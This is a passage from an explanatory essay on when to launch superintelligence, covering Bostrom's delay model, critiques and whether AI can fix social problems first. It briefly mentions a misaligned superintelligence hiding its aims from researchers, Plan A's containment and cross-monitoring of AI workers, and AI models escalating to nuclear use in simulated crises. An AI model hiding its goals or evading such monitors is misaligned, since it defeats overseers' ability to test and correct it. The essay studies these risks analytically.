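| Additional years lose value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delays tend to be modest, and in the two right-hand columns they are. The delays in the first column depend much more on the assumptions. Applying an ordinary discount rate changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, and doubling the quality of later life changes it back. If safety research is slow, anyone who is unsure how to value a life in the year 2400 can learn little from the model about how long to wait.

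### Slow down at the end

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess how well their methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it, adjust it and use it in their research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. He therefore splits the wait into the time until AGI exists and a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely.

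One of his scenarios starts on the day AGI becomes available. The last column works out what happens to a risk of 50%.

| Stage of the pause | Length | Risk falls by | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | About 4 months | 70% a year | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% a year | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% a year | 20% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% a year | 18% after 5 more years |

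The best pause here lasts 1.3 years and ends when the fast progress does. If the starting risk is 5%, the best pause is under four months, and at 80% it is 6.3 years.

In another scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If the risk is 50% today, the best pause is again 1.3 years. But if people could also bring AGI forward, they should do so immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would accept a risk of about 26% instead of 20% in order to launch five years earlier.

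He adds that the length of the pause can depend on safety tests rather than being fixed in advance. If the tests are informative, the best plan is to launch sooner when the system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing. Testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years in one scenario and lengthens it from 1.3 to 3.2 years in another.

The advice depends on the burst of progress, which is an assumption. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its aims. Researchers could then learn less from the real system than Bostrom hopes, and might be falsely reassured.

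A pause of 1.3 years would also be too short for most social reforms. If Bostrom's figures are right, governments would have to do most of their preparation before AGI exists, but he would shorten that period if he could.

### A simpler rule for waiting

A simplified rule shows how social conditions affect the best delay. The rule and its resulting figures are not in Bostrom's paper. Let P be the risk of launching now, s the proportion by which that risk falls each year, and m the background hazard, here a person's yearly chance of dying from anything except advanced AI.

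Suppose people want the best chance of living to see a successful launch. If they wait a year, a fraction m of them die first. In return, the chance of success rises from 1 − P to 1 − P + sP, which is a relative gain of sP/(1 − P). So waiting pays as long as

sP/(1 − P) > m

and the best moment to launch comes when P has fallen to m/(m + s).

With P = 50%, s = 5% and m = 1/40, another year brings a gain of 5% at a cost of 2.5%, so people should wait. After about eight years the risk is down to 33%, the gain has shrunk to 2.5%, and they should launch. (Bostrom's full formula gives 8.8 years, mostly because it also counts the years that people live while they wait.)

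| Conditions | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2.5%, s = 5% | 8 years | 33% | 54% |
| Half the background hazard | 18 years | 20% | 64% |
| Twice the speed of safety progress | 9 years | 20% | 64% |
| Both | 15 years | 11% | 74% |

An immediate launch would give people a 50% chance, and under the original conditions even the best-timed delay adds only four percentage points. Improving the conditions adds more. Halving the background hazard (m) and doubling the rate of safety progress (s) benefit people equally, but the length of the delay differs greatly. A lower hazard makes waiting less dangerous, so people can wait another ten years. Faster safety progress achieves more in each year, so people get the same safety with only one extra year.

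Under the same rule, the best wait is zero if the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 2.5% a year, or if the background hazard is 5%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that a 50% risk would fall by one percentage point a year, which makes s about 2%. That rate favoured waiting when state risk was the only cost, but it favours launching immediately once the ordinary deaths of people alive today also count as a cost.

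Older people should want an earlier launch than younger people. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. Someone expected to live ten more years has about a 10% chance of dying each year and should want a launch at once, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait about 14 years. Bostrom concludes that people who are ill, poor or unhappy should also want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may have less time left. On this argument alone, a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch earlier.

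### What better conditions change

Most of the background hazard in this calculation comes from disease and old age, so better medicine and public health would lower it. World life expectancy is about 73. If everyone could expect to live as long as people in Japan do, the average person would have roughly 52 years left instead of 40, and the best delay would rise from eight years to about twelve.

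A medical breakthrough could justify a much longer delay. Bostrom imagines people learning that, within five years, the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% without AGI. They could then postpone AGI for 50 years at a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today. He also considers cutting the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year in the scenario where AGI is already available and its risk starts at 50%. The best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 if people discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

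Peace has a small effect on how long it is best to wait. A 1% chance each year of a war that kills a tenth of humanity would add only 0.1 percentage points to an annual hazard of 2.5%, and removing that chance of war would lengthen the best wait by about half a year.

The danger could also grow during a delay. People might use AI that falls short of AGI to make biological weapons or swarms of armed drones, or it might raise the stakes between rival states enough to cause a war. More advanced AI could perhaps help defend against these threats, so a pause would leave the world exposed for longer. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in death rates around the time AGI becomes possible is more likely to be a rise than a fall, because new medicines take years to test and distribute. When he doubles the death rate, the best pause for a starting risk of 80% shrinks from 6.3 years to 2.6.

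That is a sound reason not to let a pause last longer than it needs to, but a doubled hazard is an extreme assumption. An extra 2.5% annual risk of death would mean about 200 million more deaths a year, over twice the total for the Second World War. Smaller disasters would shorten the best delay only slightly, unless they threatened to end civilisation.

Peace and good institutions probably have more effect through s. Reducing much of the risk of a launch takes political as well as technical work. A year in which two governments start inspecting each other's data centres lowers P by more than a year in which they only accuse each other. Rival developers who share safety research should also make faster progress than those who hide it.

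*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives similar reasons to expect institutions to do better if AGI comes later. If AI's abilities also grow more gradually, governments get more warning of a problem and are more likely to have trustworthy AI to help them solve it. If AGI arrived in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, there would also be eight or eighteen more years of progress in science, philosophy and the design of institutions. According to the essay, the effect would probably be strongest for problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming, especially catastrophic risks, followed by concentration of power.

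Nobody has measured s, and it could change during a delay. Governments might cooperate well in the first two years and lose interest in the third. The value of a delay depends on what people do with it, so a promise to wait ten years is worth little without a reason to think the risk will keep falling.

### If future generations count

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom had reached almost the opposite conclusion about delay. He estimated how many people could live around other stars if humanity spread through its part of the universe. Even on his most cautious assumptions, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second that settling those stars is delayed.

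This is a weak case for haste, because the stars will last for billions of years. If humanity's future would otherwise last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point chance of losing it all. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He noted even at the time that speed matters more on a person-affecting view, because people alive today might benefit only if progress comes quickly.

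The waiting rule shows the same contrast on a smaller scale. If the aim is for humanity to survive, ordinary deaths no longer count as part of m, because a new generation replaces the old one. m then includes only the state risks, which come to about 0.002% a year on Ord's estimates. With P at 50% and s at 5%, the best wait rises from eight years to about 143. If the state risk is instead 0.1% a year, 50 times as high, the best wait is still about 65 years.

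These figures assume that safety research keeps cutting the risk by 5% a year for generations and that governments can enforce the delay throughout, which is doubtful. But they do show that the disagreement over timing is largely moral, because two people could agree on every fact about AI and still favor delays that differ by more than a century.

Peace also matters directly on this view, because the danger of nuclear war is a large part of m. Halving the state risk would make it worth waiting another 14 years.

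Philosophers disagree about which view is right. According to Elliott Thornley, the person-affecting view is appealing because no existing person is worse off if people decline to create someone who would have had a good life. But most people would think human extinction terrible even if everyone alive first enjoyed a long and happy life.

Even moderate concern for future generations can more than double the delay worth having, with fairly little loss to people alive today. In Bostrom's model, with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, a wait of 8.8 years is best for people alive today. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%. The loss is small because, near the best date, the added safety nearly makes up for the deaths during several more years of waiting.

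### What economists add

A delay might also slow economic growth, which in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model keeps people at dangerous levels of technology for longer. In an invented example, humanity faces a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year for a century, until it can afford good protection. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61%. If growth is twice as fast and the dangerous stage lasts only 50 years, the chance is 78%. Even if faster growth raises the yearly danger to 0.8%, the chance is 67%, still higher than with slower growth.

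Aschenbrenner published an earlier version of the model alone in 2020, and in it he called this stage a "time of perils". In Bostrom's summary, faster growth may increase the danger in the short run but still improve humanity's long-run chances.

This is an argument against a delay that holds back the whole economy. It applies less to a delay that stops only the largest AI projects, since people can keep getting richer and spend some of the money on vaccines or safer laboratories. It also assumes that greater wealth makes societies safer, but a government that spends the money on more missiles would not leave the time of perils any sooner.

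Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) examines when a society should stop using a dangerous AI. In his example, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. As people get richer, they value extra income less and staying alive more. Society should stop using the AI once people value a year of life at ten times a year's spending, because the benefit of 10% growth then only just offsets the 1% risk of extinction.

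Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth about six times a year's spending. This ratio rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, the ratio goes up by one each time incomes multiply by about 2.7. Four such increases take 40 years and make people 55 times richer, and people would accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, which many economists think is realistic, people should stop after four or five years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

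A modest change in an assumption about people's preferences therefore changes the recommended policy from reckless to cautious. Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates, which are central to Bostrom's own model too. A much longer life is a stronger reason to risk everyone's life than more money, which is a weak reason, especially for people who are already comfortable.

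Jones's result also suggests that a society should become more careful as it gets richer. If governments reduce poverty before advanced AI arrives, people will have more to lose from a failed launch and will probably be more willing to wait.

### What Bostrom's model leaves out

Many readers objected to Bostrom's decision to leave out future people. In the comments on the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The simple model supports this point, because in it any gamble with more than about a 3% chance of success is better than no gamble.

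Bostrom replies that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. Another reader defends him by arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, not about descendants centuries from now.

Häggström isn't satisfied with this kind of reply. He thinks the caveat lets Bostrom put forward a reckless conclusion and then disown it, and that Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the one about future generations for later. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, because the paper's motto is much easier to remember than the restriction stated in its title and introduction.

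A different objection arises from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom writes that the risk could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. Suppose a lottery would kill 97 people out of 100 and give the other three another 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that everyone has now, so people should accept the lottery if life expectancy is the test. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Yet a 97% chance of extinction seems even worse, because the lottery would at least leave survivors who could rebuild.

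Bostrom has answered that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises under certain assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later versions include other considerations. He adds that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to a lottery because its results are so unequal.

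These replies correct a misreading of the 97% figure, but the later versions still favour launching at high risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, his version with discounting and diminishing value favours launching when the risk is about 21%, which gives each person roughly a one-in-five chance of being killed.

The model also assumes that everyone gets the 1,400 years. If only one person in ten received the treatment and the rest lived as long as before, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the simple threshold would still be 77%. Nine people in ten would then be risking their lives with no prospect of living longer. So a person who expects to be left out has good reason to support a delay until fair access is settled.

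Bostrom's calculation leaves out outcomes that may be worse than death, such as permanent rule by a dictator who controls the AI. These would be a reason to wait for better checks on power. But he also points out that misaligned AI might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

His treatment of ordinary deaths probably makes the best wait too short. In the model, people die at a constant 2.5% a year, which gives the right average of 40 years of remaining life but puts too many of the deaths early. About 0.75% of the world's population now dies each year, and with that figure the simplified rule gives a wait of 27 years instead of eight. That is too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older. The best wait under these assumptions is therefore between eight and 27 years.

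### Who gets to choose

Researchers who make calculations of this kind work out the best date for people without asking them. Häggström suspects that if someone asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, most would react with disbelief rather than answer 20% or even 1%. They may also care about children, traditions and the survival of humanity. An advocate of speed could reply that people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström calls that paternalism and rejects it when everyone could die as a result.

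Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of those it puts at risk. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, an omission that Häggström considers shockingly elitist.

In the web discussion, Bostrom answers a similar objection with his surgery example. The patient makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the odds to inform it. He also expects the actual process to be neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is more useful to ask how the people involved might improve the outcome.

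The comparison with surgery is weakest here because a patient who accepts a risky operation endangers only herself, while a company that launches superintelligence endangers everyone, including people who refused the risk. A vote would settle who decides, but a 90-year-old and a 20-year-old would still have different interests. Even if the vote were fair, the majority would be choosing how much risk to impose on the minority.

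A majority might also keep postponing the launch. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each successive group may have good personal reasons to wait. Competition would probably prevent this where there are many developers, but a single world authority could postpone the launch indefinitely. One safeguard would be to agree in advance to launch once independent tests show that the risk has fallen below a set level, instead of on a set date. But the young and the old would still disagree about the level, and Bostrom assumes in his own model that tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

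## Could AI fix these problems before superintelligence arrives?

The reform times in the earlier comparisons are for people working with little or no help from AI. People who want to develop AI quickly think that even AI well short of superintelligence could shorten many of those times. They think it makes sense to build AI about as good as human experts, use it to repair society, and then launch superintelligence.

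How much time AI could save depends on why a reform is slow. Some reforms are slow because nobody knows how to solve the problem cheaply, and AI can help most directly with these. Others are slow because people who would lose from a known solution refuse to agree to it, or because children have to grow up or a gas has to leave the air. Suppose a reform takes 20 years: five for research and design, ten for agreement, and five for the problem to respond. If AI does the research and design ten times as fast, the reform still takes 15.5 years.

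| Problem | What AI may speed up | What depends on consent | What takes physical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Treatments for the diseases of old age, robots for care work | Pension ages, immigration, couples' decisions about children | Babies need about 20 years to become workers |
| Environment | Cheaper clean energy, better forecasts | Who closes oilfields and who pays for it | Building power stations, waiting for the atmosphere |
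| Economy | Productivity, finding people who need help | Who owns AI and who pays tax on it | Little, once a government has the money |
| Peace | Checking treaties, finding terms that suit both sides | Whether rivals will give up an advantage | Dismantling weapons, building a record of good behaviour |
| Privacy | Better encryption, catching illegal tracking | Whether companies and governments will give up useful data | Nobody can recall data that others have copied |

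### Population and the environment

AI might relieve the problems of an ageing population without making the population younger. Robots could do the work of missing workers, and people who stayed healthy for longer could retire later. A country would then not need to wait 20 years for extra babies to grow up. But the government would have to tax the owners of the robots to pay for pensions, which would cause a dispute over money.

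Weather forecasting shows how quickly AI can add to knowledge about the environment. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI system alongside its physics-based one. The centre reported that the AI system was up to 20% better on some measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. Better warnings can save lives, but people still have to build physical defences such as sea walls.

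AI also uses a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that their use had grown by about 12% a year since 2017. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now. AI accounts for only part of this use but is the main reason for its growth. The effect is much larger in some places. The agency expected data centres to account for nearly half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030.

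Generating electricity for data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, around 0.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The International Energy Agency expected this to reach 300 million tonnes by 2035, or 500 million if AI grows very fast. It estimated that wide use of existing AI tools in factories, buildings and transport could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, far more than AI would add. But it saw little sign that companies would adopt the tools so widely. Even the full cut would close only about 7% of the gap between the emissions implied by countries' pledges for 2035 and the path that the UN Environment Programme recommends.

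Cheaper technology could do much more than efficiency. If AI helped engineers design a cement plant that was cleaner and also cheaper to run, companies would want it even without a treaty. They would still take decades to replace their existing plants, because cement plants are expensive and last a long time.

### Work and poverty

During the pandemic, Togo paid people by mobile phone and used AI to decide whom to pay next. Researchers trained a model to estimate poverty from satellite images and phone records. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) found that the model wrongly left out 4–21% fewer poor people than the alternatives the government was considering, which chose people by where they lived or what work they did. Using a full register of households would have been more accurate, but Togo didn't have one and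 couldn't make one then. AI therefore saved time on the part of the job that was limited by information, but the money had to come from donors and the government.

AI may also be making it harder for young people to start a career. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen study records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In August 2025 they reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. In the economists' August 2026 update, employment among these young workers was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and the economists don't claim that AI is pushing large numbers of people out of work.

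The cause is uncertain, because technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys with official Danish records for 11 exposed occupations and found no significant effect on pay or hours up to the end of 2024. Both findings could be true, since employers may stop hiring beginners well before they cut anyone's pay, and Denmark may differ from the United States. But if AI caused the American gap, the damage to jobs has started years before any government has begun to share out AI's profits.

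### Can AI help people agree?

Consent is the obstacle AI seems least able to remove, so evidence that it can help people agree is especially important. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, which built the system. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people would reach agreement if they reasoned together under the right conditions.

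Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One AI model drafted many group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those predictions to hold a simulated election. Members then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used these to write new statements, and members voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

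To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received some training and could earn a bonus when the group preferred their statement, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The AI's statements averaged 126 words against the humans' 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

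Criticism improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised version to the first one 64–68% of the time. People might prefer a later version only because they have put more work into it, so the researchers ran another test with 245 people, in which a system that hadn't seen the criticisms wrote some of the new statements. Participants ranked those statements below the ones that used the criticisms. Groups also became less divided, which didn't happen when people only read each other's opinions.

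The researchers repeated the experiment in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public and got the same main results. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. Whether this is a fault depends on what a fair compromise is.

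That repetition came from the same team, and other researchers have had mixed results with related systems. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) had groups of three discuss how to divide money among charities. Satisfaction averaged 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, and people rated their group's effectiveness at 4.5 without one and 4.4 with one. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the task and measures were different, but it is a reason not to expect AI to improve every discussion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) gives more reason to think AI can bring together people who disagree.

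People also have to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review, describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they already distrusted AI. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that a mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but each participant must still read, write and come back. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, whose reply to the experiment is discussed in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, suspect that participants trusted the machine partly because they thought it was objective, although its designers had chosen how to rank and combine opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection to the aim itself from another critic, Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted people to steer a debate towards consensus.

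The larger limit is that nobody in the experiment had to give anything up. Five strangers only had to accept a paragraph on a question such as the voting age. Tessler and colleagues open their 2026 paper with a harder case, the American system for allocating donated kidneys, where any new rule would move some patients down the list. Public consultation produced a rule that doctors and patients praised, but according to the paper it took 20 years. AI could surely have shortened the rounds of drafting and comment, but it is harder to say how much it would have shortened the argument over who should wait longer.

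### Rivals and secrets

AI might help governments agree on deals that would benefit both sides but that they sometimes fail to reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a deal that requires each side to reveal a secret. Two AI negotiators could learn both secrets, work out terms, report only the terms, and forget the rest. AI might also inspect a site for treaty violations without telling the other country anything else about it. These methods could make an arms treaty much quicker to negotiate and check.

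They don't help much if two governments want the same island, or if one is winning a race and wants to stay ahead. Advice from AI could also make a crisis worse. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the political scientist Kenneth Payne had leading AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Real leaders can reject such advice, and models may behave differently in a game than when lives are at stake, but the result is a reason not to hand negotiations to them now.

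AI has weakened privacy more clearly than it has any of the other four. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could identify the people behind anonymous accounts. In one test, they removed identifying details from profiles on the forum Hacker News and had the system look for the same people on LinkedIn. In the best result across several such tests, 90% of the matches the system proposed were correct, and it found 68% of all the true matches, while older methods found almost none.

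The researchers needed to know the right answers, so they either used people who had publicly linked their accounts or split one person's posts in two. Someone who works hard to stay anonymous may be harder to find. But most people have never needed to work hard at it, because no one would spend days reading ten years of their posts. AI removes that protection, even for posts written before AI existed. Engineers can also use AI to improve encryption, but encryption doesn't hide what a person has already published. A law could forbid companies to identify people this way, but as with earlier privacy laws, the police and intelligence agencies would probably be exempt.

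### Plan A's 2030s

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed account of a society that uses AI to fix its problems before building superintelligence. In the plan, a treaty between the United States and China keeps AI at expert level from the mid-2030s until about 2040. During those roughly five years, billions of AI workers, each as able as a leading scientist, research alignment and nearly everything else.

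In the scenario, these workers run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Astral Codex Ten explains that these safeguards would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the two governments stop before building one.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments then limit growth to 100% a year. China's economy never grew by much more than 15% in a year during its long boom. The limit is partly meant to keep the peace. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would become nine times larger relative to China within a decade, and China might act to prevent that. The governments also confine the fastest growth to special zones that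 every country can monitor, so that nobody can use a factory for new medicines to make a biological weapon.

In the scenario, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend. The dividend starts in 2033 at $25,000 a year for each person and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, whereas an economy that doubled every year would grow only fourfold. The dividend rises so fast because it is tied to the supply of computing power, so the increase doesn't mean that people can buy 64 times as much food or housing.

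Daniel Kokotajlo expects people in this world to have all the goods they need, while old political parties and ideologies collapse. He describes life as "bewildering and scary" but possibly good. In the scenario, governments give the AI control of dangerous powers such as nuclear weapons around 2040, once researchers are very sure that it is aligned. Presidents still make policy, but the AI would refuse an order to launch missiles during a coup.

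### Where would the political will come from?

Plan A's good results depend on several assumptions, most of which it defends at length. Two of these are that guards and monitoring can contain expert-level AI, and that AI can make an economy grow far faster than ever before. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) cites a research survey that found explosive growth plausible but far from guaranteed. Many economists expect far less growth. In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would make the American economy about 1.5% larger by 2035. With so little added growth, governments would have no easy surplus to share and would have to raise taxes to fund the dividend.

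Even if AI produces enough wealth for everyone, governments still have to decide to share it. Alexander calls the part of the scenario where AI solves most problems a "pleasant fantasy" and asks what would give politicians the will to act. The authors answer that AI advice would. They imagine forecasting systems that have been right so often that voters, journalists and politicians rely on them. If such a system predicted that one policy would lead to mass poverty and another to wide prosperity, people would believe it and vote accordingly.

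AI can change minds to some extent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But companies may be harder to persuade, because accepting a forecast could mean accepting a new tax, while people usually lose nothing by giving up a conspiracy theory. Anyone can also use persuasive AI to argue for a falsehood, so people may become more resistant to all advice, including good advice.

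Governments could already get better advice than they do. Forethought's paper points out that officials can consult impartial experts, yet choose advisers largely for loyalty, shared opinions and personal acquaintance. A politician who ignores economists today could also ignore better advice from AI. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* recommends showing AI companies and governments early how useful AI advice can be, so that they invest in it before the most important decisions. That would probably help leaders who want to decide well but lack information.

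Plan A's treaty also has to come before its years of trusted AI advice, so leaders must take the hardest step without much of the help that is supposed to make them willing to take it. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the scenario left its political assumptions unstated. It assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI and relations with China as one problem, which few politicians do. The reader also asked why a government so alarmed by AI companies wouldn't just take them over, since voters often prefer the simplest solution and America once banned alcohol.

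Kokotajlo accepts that society can't keep pace with AI. AI might think 100 times as fast as people, but people still have to learn, argue and change their minds at the usual speed. He expects AI assistants to help them do this faster, so that society changes at a speed somewhere between the two. Reforms that need the consent of millions seem likely to move at closer to human speed.

### Why not leave the rest to superintelligence?

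If people can't fix all these problems in time, they might concentrate on alignment and leave the rest to an aligned superintelligence. Forethought's paper supports this approach for some problems. For example, a chemist who spends the next five years searching for drugs by hand may find that AI can repeat the work in a week. But waiting would be a mistake for many other problems.

Some dangers come too early for superintelligence to fix. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a government or an AI company. The group would then control any superintelligence built later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. AI could probably help people take over more easily than it could take over alone, so this danger may also come before the danger from misaligned superintelligence.

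Other opportunities disappear as people learn who will win. Suppose the United States and China could promise that whoever gets superintelligence first will leave the other a fifth of the world's power. Each additional share of power is probably worth less than the last, so assume for illustration that a fifth of it is worth 45% as much as all of it, and four-fifths is worth 89%. Each government should then accept the deal unless it thinks its own chance of winning is above about 81%. Both could easily accept today, but once one has won, it has nothing to gain by sharing. Nobody has yet designed a way to enforce the promise after one side wins, but there will be even less reason to design one later.

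Institutions also have fixed timetables. A president serves for years, and governments must learn enough to negotiate a new treaty. Whoever holds office when superintelligence arrives will decide how to use it, and voters may have no chance to replace them during the few critical months.

The paper illustrates a fast transition by compressing the events of 1925–2025 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real decision, thought they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only a day. Because AI would not speed up everything equally, a closer comparison is a century of normal technological change in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

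These points are convincing about power and treaties but weaker about climate change or poverty, where an aligned superintelligence with honest owners might well make up for lost years. They support early work on the few conditions that must be in place before advanced AI arrives, more than work on all five problems.

### Would superintelligence be any use?

The 2025 philosophy paper *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that a superintelligence probably wouldn't help much even then. It is partly a response to Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, who said in 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and should bet on AI to solve the problem.

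The paper argues that bats, chimpanzees and people are each good at different things, so it makes little sense to place all minds on a single scale and assume that more is always better. Nobody knows how to build a machine that excels at everything. Such a machine could perhaps solve any solvable problem, but it might need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change would come too late. A more limited machine is easier to imagine, but it might lack the abilities that people need from it. The paper adds that a machine able to solve problems that people can't would need freedom to set its own goals, and might then choose bad ones.

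Its most important argument is that problems such as climate change and poverty may have no acceptable solution, in which case no amount of intelligence could find one. These problems persist largely because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their short-term interests. A solution would need to work, cost little enough, and be morally acceptable to everyone.

The paper's doubts about timing have held up less well. Much of its evidence on the failings of AI dates from 2023 or earlier, before models could do several days' worth of a programmer's work. That progress makes "not in the foreseeable future" harder to defend, though it doesn't prove superintelligence is close. The paper also says the climate damage from pursuing superintelligence could itself lead to human extinction, which is hard to believe when data centres account for about 0.3% of emissions.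 The bet on AI is bad mainly if it persuades governments to give up on other climate measures.

Optimists have a good answer to the argument about interests. New knowledge can change what people want to agree to, as the substitutes for CFCs did. When solar panels became cheap, countries that had resisted climate policy bought them to save money. Forethought's paper adds that rising incomes seem to make war less likely. Fighting over a slightly larger share makes less sense when there is much to gain from cooperation. Alexander makes a similar case to people who oppose any slowdown. He says Plan A's cautious world would cure cancer by 2035, which is sooner than most of them expect even without a slowdown.

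AI can help most where the dispute is about cost. It could make clean energy so cheap that nobody has to sacrifice anything for it, but it can't satisfy two governments that each want to be the most powerful in the world. Richer societies also don't always share their wealth, as the slow progress of the global minimum tax suggests.

The reply also works only if there is enough time between AI that can help and AI that is too dangerous to control. Some of the help can start now. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, its spread over the next 20 years would change society about as much as the internet did. But the largest benefits in Plan A come from expert-level AI, which the scenario puts about two months before superintelligence if development runs at full speed. A government can send everyone a payment in two months, but it can't negotiate an arms treaty, replace its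 power stations or hold an election on who should own the robots. If the two-month estimate is even roughly right, someone would have to hold AI at expert level for years for it to repair society first.

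## Does it do more good to delay AI or to prepare society?

People who want advanced AI to turn out well must decide how to divide their limited money, time and influence between delaying AI and preparing society. The same five tests apply to both strategies.

| Test | Delaying AI | Preparing society |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Low: the authors of Plan A gave it, or something like it, 5–20% | Almost none for repairing everything by 2030, but much better for single measures |
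| Speed | Inspections could begin about two years after serious talks start | From weeks for cash payments to decades for pensions |
| Who must agree | The United States and China, and later every country with enough chips | Often one government or company |
| Value of partial success | A country that stops alone gains perhaps six months and may hand the lead to a less careful rival | Each finished measure helps by itself |
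| Result of failure | The race resumes, possibly faster and with more distrust | AI arrives on the same date in a society that isn't ready |

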